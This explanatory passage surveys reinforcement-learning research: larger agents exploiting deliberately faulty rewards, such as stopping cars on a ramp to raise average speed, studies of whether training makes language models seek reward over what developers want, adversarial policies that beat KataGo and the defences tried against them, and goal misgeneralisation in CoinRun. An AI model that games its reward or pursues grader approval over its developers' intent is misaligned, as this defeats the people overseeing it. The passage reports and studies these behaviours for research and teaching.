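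Several attempts at a puzzle might help even if the players were identical, so Zahavy and colleagues had player 0 search each Lichess puzzle repeatedly with different random choices. Player 0 solved fewer puzzles in these attempts than an equal number of different players did.

The researchers also combined three ordinary AlphaZero agents that differed only in their random seeds. On all five puzzle sets, the three together solved more puzzles than the first agent alone. The agents had therefore learned to solve partly different puzzles, although nothing in their training encouraged them to differ.

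In games against AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, player 0 scored 54.25%, an advantage of about 30 Elo points. Player 0 was the strongest overall but not the best in any single opening, and choosing the best player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, or about 50 Elo points. The researchers chose each player using results from hundreds of other games in the same opening, so the extra 20 points depended on trying the players out first.

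### When a larger network changes its strategy

Designers who forecast from smaller agents assume that a trend will continue, but a larger agent may switch to a different strategy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine deliberately faulty rewards across four simulated tasks. They trained networks of different sizes on each faulty reward and measured how well the policies did on the intended reward.

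| Simulated task | Faulty rewards tested | Intended reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting restrictions in an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flying a plane in the game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls the acceleration of the automated cars, while a model of human driving controls the others. The intended reward was higher for shorter commutes and gentler acceleration, but the faulty one replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

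Smaller networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp instead. Cars on the highway no longer had to brake for merging cars, so the average speed rose. But the passengers on the ramp were stuck, so the average commute became much longer.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges at 15 metres per second and the others slow from 20 to 18, the average speed is 17.9. If the ramp car stops and the others stay at 20, the average speed is 19.0. Over one kilometre, the average journey takes 56 seconds if the ramp car merges. If it stops and takes ten minutes to get through, the average rises to 76 seconds, even though the other 20 drivers arrive sooner.

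A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen ordinary merging and might have expected larger ones to merge more smoothly. The two rewards were negatively correlated in this task, so checking their correlation would have warned the designer. But Pan and colleagues found positive correlations in most of the other tasks, including some where the intended reward still fell.

Factors other than network size also mattered. In another traffic test, agents that could control acceleration more precisely earned about the same faulty reward but less of the intended one. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement eventually had a similar effect.

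Whether some of these results count as failures depends on what the researchers chose as the intended reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the intended reward included the political cost of acting before the public could see a problem. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but raised the expected cost of treatment. Some people would prefer these results, though few would defend leaving passengers on a ramp.

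The researchers deliberately put the faults in the rewards, so the five failures out of nine don't measure how often rewards fail in practice. The experiments are better evidence that a small agent's good behaviour may not carry over to a larger one.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. In one traffic task, a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 88.9% of the time. In the epidemic task, the same detector did so 45.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. These detectors measure how much a policy differs from the checked policy, and a very different policy may have found either an exploit or a better solution.

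Abrupt changes can also happen within one training run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory in which training moves from simple policies with poor results to more complex ones with better results. In a simulated grid, performance improved in sudden steps as policies became more complex. The theory gives designers a reason to expect jumps, but they would still need to work out what the next strategy will be.

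### Varied training and general strategies

Researchers have begun to develop theories about which strategies training will favour. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures that make traits (recognisable features of a model's behaviour) more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what will earn reward and does that.

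A simplified calculation shows how variety can have this effect. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, each in one environment. Every environment has its own trick, which becomes 1.1 times as common with each round in that environment. A general strategy is less effective, but it works everywhere and becomes 1.05 times as common with every round. It starts out one-thousandth as common as each trick.

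With one environment, the trick grows by a factor of about 190 million and the general strategy by about 17,000, so the trick ends up far more common. With ten environments, each trick gets only 20 rounds and grows by a factor of 6.7. The general strategy still grows by about 17,000, so although it starts out rarer, it ends up 2.6 times as common as each trick. Domain randomisation helps robots for a similar reason.

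*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

These calculations suggest that training favours general strategies of any kind. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, also works across many environments. More varied training could therefore make a model better at arithmetic, more inclined to seek reward, or both. To predict which, a designer would need to know how common each trait is at the start of training and how much reward it brings.

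Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework in experiments with several training set-ups and models. Showing that it explains changes during training is easier than using it to forecast them. In a demanding test of its forecasts, researchers would state beforehand which traits should spread, then vary only the number of environments while keeping the amount of computation fixed.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a language model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have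 been too short or too uniform to favour reward-seeking, or the original result may depend on details of OpenAI's model. One failed replication can't show which explanation is right.

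## How trained agents behave with unfamiliar opponents, partners and settings

An agent trained by self-play meets only opponents and partners that play much as it does, in the environments its designers provide. A high score under those conditions doesn't measure how well the agent handles different styles of play or changes to the environment. Researchers test this by training opponents to find its weaknesses, pairing it with unfamiliar partners, and moving objects that stayed in the same place throughout training.

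### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker played against it and learned from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

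The researchers' first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass while behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

Researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. When KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, more than enough to outplay the best professionals, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the repaired version and 97.3% against the original. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million continuations per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

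The attacker plays Go so badly that a novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. Beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat beginners. An Elo rating gives each player a single number, so it can't represent this circle.

A policy's exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beat it:

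exploitability(π) = max J(π′, π) − v

J(π′, π) is the average score of an opponent π′ against π, the maximum is over all possible opponents, and v is the score that perfect play guarantees. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo means that its exploitability is at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. Self-play can in theory bring exploitability down to zero, but here it produced a superhuman player that was still highly exploitable.

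### The ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed ring around a few of the attacker's stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

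A person can see that the ring is running out of space, because the rule for capturing stones is the same for groups of any shape. The Go expert on the team thought that even someone who had played for a few months might find the move that saves it. KataGo's network has to judge from learned patterns whether a group will survive, and such rings are very rare in normal games. In some positions, the researchers broke the ring by changing a single stone. This left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged, but many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position completely differently.

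Training on human games might not have prevented the error, since people rarely build these rings either. People handle them by applying a general rule to an unfamiliar shape. Like AlphaGo Zero, which was late to learn ladders, KataGo was a very strong program that lacked something beginners know.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* describes him as a highly ranked amateur.

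The plan also sometimes worked against programs the attacker had never played. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. Those rates are low, but even top professionals almost never beat either program.

The ring attack is a strategy that a machine discovered and a person could learn. Players had used KataGo for study since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before. But the attack works only against certain programs, and a person who tried it on another person would probably lose.

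### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions containing rings. This worked well against the original attacker, so the researchers trained new attackers.

The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play.

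For the third defence, the researchers trained a transformer from scratch to play Go. KataGo's convolutional network combined information from neighbouring points layer by layer, which its developer had suggested might make large rings hard to judge. A transformer can combine information from distant points directly. The trained transformer won two of three games against professionals.

| Defence | New attack | Continuations per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
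|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
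| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions prevented the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marked the moves the rule forbids.

The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, provided it searched a little. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move. But the defence did not carry over well between rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them, though Tseng and colleagues say people would find them all about equally easy to handle. Pelrine used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 version on his third attempt, with KataGo examining 4,096 continuations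 per move.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent whose only opponent evaluates positions the same way has little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. They didn't test this directly, but they recommend training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network substantially reduced the original attacker's average success rate from 70.44%. The nine-round experiment is a reason for caution, since resisting an old attacker is much easier than resisting one trained against the new defence.

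By September 2026, KataGo's public training run had moved to transformers. The change may make the program stronger, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that it alone will remove the ring weakness.

Another approach is to search directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which looks for a varied collection of such situations, much like the search for varied walking gaits. This is faster than training an attacker and works with many kinds of agent. It could also show designers several weaknesses at once, whereas an attacker tends to keep using the first one that lets it win.

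### Champions who adapt

A person given a head start can also beat KataGo without the ring. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, as Kang (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. According to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), Shin began with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

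In the second game, Shin chose a long corner sequence called the Flying Dagger to fill the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He won by protecting his lead. Programs trained by self-play have had trouble with this sequence before. KataGo's developer had added positions from it to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which was trained without such additions, lost a game to a professional who played it.

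The Stratego program Ataraxos seems to be a counterexample to the idea that self-play leaves serious weaknesses, because the champion Pim Niemeijer could adapt over their 20 games and still lost the match. Sokota and colleagues also tested a version for Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces per side. That version won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, who had more games to look for a weakness.

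These results are good evidence that a strong player can't quickly find a way to beat Ataraxos, but they are a weaker test than the one KataGo failed. Niemeijer played 20 games using his own judgement, while KataGo's attacker trained for 545 million steps and could query a copy of its opponent's network. For most of that training, the attacker rarely beat a version of KataGo that used search. If 20 games against a champion were enough to expose such weaknesses, players would probably have found the ring during the three years before the attack.

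Ataraxos may be less exploitable because it chooses partly at random and its training method limits the cycling between strategies that self-play can produce when information is hidden. Wang and colleagues suggested methods of this general kind as possible defences for Go. Training an attacker against a frozen copy of Ataraxos, with a budget like the one used against KataGo, would be a comparable test.

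### Private conventions in Hanabi

Unfamiliar partners cause a different problem from unfamiliar opponents, because a partner isn't trying to make the agent fail. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see the others' cards but not their own, and players share information mainly through a limited supply of hints. A hint names a colour or a number, but players can agree to give it an extra meaning, such as "red" also meaning "play your newest card".

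Self-play agents invent their own conventions, and each training run may arrive at different ones. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues measured the effect in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Agents trained by self-play averaged 24.0 points with their training partners but only 2.5 with partners from separate runs of the same method.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever. If they choose the same one, they receive its value, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Two agents from separate runs, each with an arbitrary favourite among the nine, match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. A sensible person playing with a stranger would choose the 0.9 lever because only that one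 stands out.

Other-play builds this reasoning into training. Before each game, it randomly relabels the things that are interchangeable for one of the partners, and the agent maximises

E_φ[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling and φ(π) is the same policy with the labels changed. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that favours one of them matches its relabelled partner one time in nine, while an agent that chooses the 0.9 lever always matches. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so a convention that treats red differently from blue no longer works.

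| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with partners from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play, also predicting own cards | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-play, also predicting own cards | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Other-play barely reduces an agent's performance with a familiar partner and greatly improves it with a stranger. Colour conventions are only part of the problem, though. Training self-play agents to predict their own hidden cards helped slightly more than other-play did, perhaps because it encourages more literal hints. Other-play also requires designers to know which things are interchangeable, and it can't prevent clashes between conventions that don't depend on labels.

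In a small test, 20 people from a board-game club averaged about 16 points with an other-play agent and about 9 with a self-play agent. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues (2021) later paired 29 people with an other-play agent and with a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people strongly preferred the rule-based partner. A respectable score therefore doesn't mean people find an agent's choices easy to follow.

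Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes further than other-play. The agent interprets each hint as if its partner had no conventions, so a hint conveys only its literal information. Agents trained this way score almost as well with partners from separate training runs as with partners from their own run.

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, published in 2025 by Tin Dizdarević and colleagues, makes it easier to test agents with human-like partners. Its stand-ins for people are networks trained to imitate play from a large collection of human games. Competitors may train on only 3,079 of those games, so they have to learn human conventions from little data. The stand-ins make tests inexpensive and repeatable, but they can't learn a partner's habits during a game as a person might.

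Sokota and colleagues report that their methods set new records for Hanabi with two to five players. Hanabi records are usually set by teams made up of copies of the same program. They may be a poor guide to how well a program plays with anyone else, since self-play agents scored only 2.5 points with strangers.

### Cooking with strangers

Overcooked is a cooperative game in which two cooks work in a cramped kitchen. In the simplified version that researchers use, the cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. They have to share the work and avoid blocking each other.

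Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some agents to play a cooking game by self-play and others with a partner that imitated recorded human players. The self-play agents scored much higher with each other than with people. Across five kitchen layouts, the agents trained with the imitation partner generally did better with people, even though that partner was itself mediocre at the game. Training this way is another form of human prior, because the agent can choose its own actions but has to earn its reward alongside a partner that behaves roughly like a person.

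Agents can also learn to cooperate with people without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 versions. The early versions wandered about and made mistakes, so the new agent couldn't rely on a competent partner with fixed habits. In a study with 114 people, it outscored agents trained by self-play or with a partner that imitated people, and participants preferred working with it.

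In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners, training agents by self-play on Overcooked kitchens drawn from billions of possible layouts. An agent can't memorise a routine for every layout, so it has to learn more general habits, such as getting out of the way. These agents worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods, although each had trained with only one partner. This fits the idea that variety favours general strategies, but an Overcooked kitchen has few tasks, and partners in other settings can differ in more ways.

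### A coin at the end of the level

Changing the setting can reveal that an agent has learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Each level has a different layout, but the coin is always at the far right.

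Once the agent was trained, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided monsters and jumped over pits, but it usually ran to the end of the level. It picked up the coin if the coin was on its way and often ran past it otherwise.

This failure is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong purpose. The reward here was correct, but in training "get the coin" and "run to the right" always earned the same reward, so nothing favoured the intended goal over the simpler one. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat went in circles because the score rewarded the wrong thing.

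The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even 2% made the agents considerably less likely to miss the coin. If an agent running to the right misses half of the coins that are somewhere else, moving the coin in 2% of levels makes it lose an average of only 0.1 points out of 10. Without any moved coins it loses nothing, so more training on the same kind of level would never correct the mistake.

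Researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved it after training, the agent still tended to go to the corner. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied similar agents in 2023 and found that they sometimes went to the cheese instead, especially when it was close to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Describing the agent's goal as reaching the corner is therefore only roughly accurate.

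These were small agents, and the researchers chose settings in which two goals would coincide. The experiments show that a correct reward is not enough, but they don't measure how often the problem arises when designers try to avoid it. The learned strategy was also not especially alien. A person who had played thousands of levels with the coin at the end might also start by running to the right, but would probably turn back after noticing the coin.

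### Can people predict what an agent will do next?

An agent's unusual strategy would cause fewer problems for its partners and supervisors if they could anticipate its actions. A few experiments have directly tested whether people can predict what an agent will do, with and without explanations of its choices.

Andrew Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game and asked them to predict its choices and describe how they thought it made decisions. One group had no explanations. A second saw maps of which parts of the screen most affected the agent's decision, a third saw bars showing how much reward of each kind the agent expected from each option, and a fourth saw both. Only the group that saw both described the agent's decision-making significantly better than the group with no explanations.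 No explanation consistently helped people predict individual choices across situations.

Prashan Madumal and colleagues (2020) had more success in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*. They told people which events the agent's action would lead to and how these would help it reach its goal. Among 120 people who watched agents play StarCraft II, those who received these explanations predicted the agents' actions better than those who received simpler ones. Explaining the purpose of an agent's action may therefore be more useful than giving people a picture of what influenced the agent.

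Neither experiment used agents chosen for having non-human strategies, so the results can't show whether such strategies are harder to predict than ordinary ones. A suitable test would have the same people predict the behavior of two equally strong agents, one with a human prior and one without.

Testing an explanation of an agent's behavior would also require unfamiliar settings. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent during training could explain every run by saying that it was going for the coin. That explanation would predict the agent's movements almost perfectly until the coin was placed somewhere else.

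### What a passed test leaves open

A single reproducible failure proves that an agent has a weakness, and Pelrine's wins show that someone may be able to exploit it without special equipment. A pass provides much less information. If an agent passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests.

The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. The repaired KataGo's perfect record against the first attacker was accurate, but it covered only that opponent, and the next one was trained specifically to find a different weakness.

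An agent's success in withstanding an attack is more informative when more effort went into the attack, but it is hard to know how much effort is enough. The original attacker made little progress against KataGo for a few hundred days of computing time on one processor before it suddenly improved. Someone who stopped the experiment before then could have reported that KataGo was robust. Two of Tseng and colleagues' later attackers also stopped improving against KataGo at high levels of search. Another attacker was winning 42% of its games against the same version, so a way to win existed.
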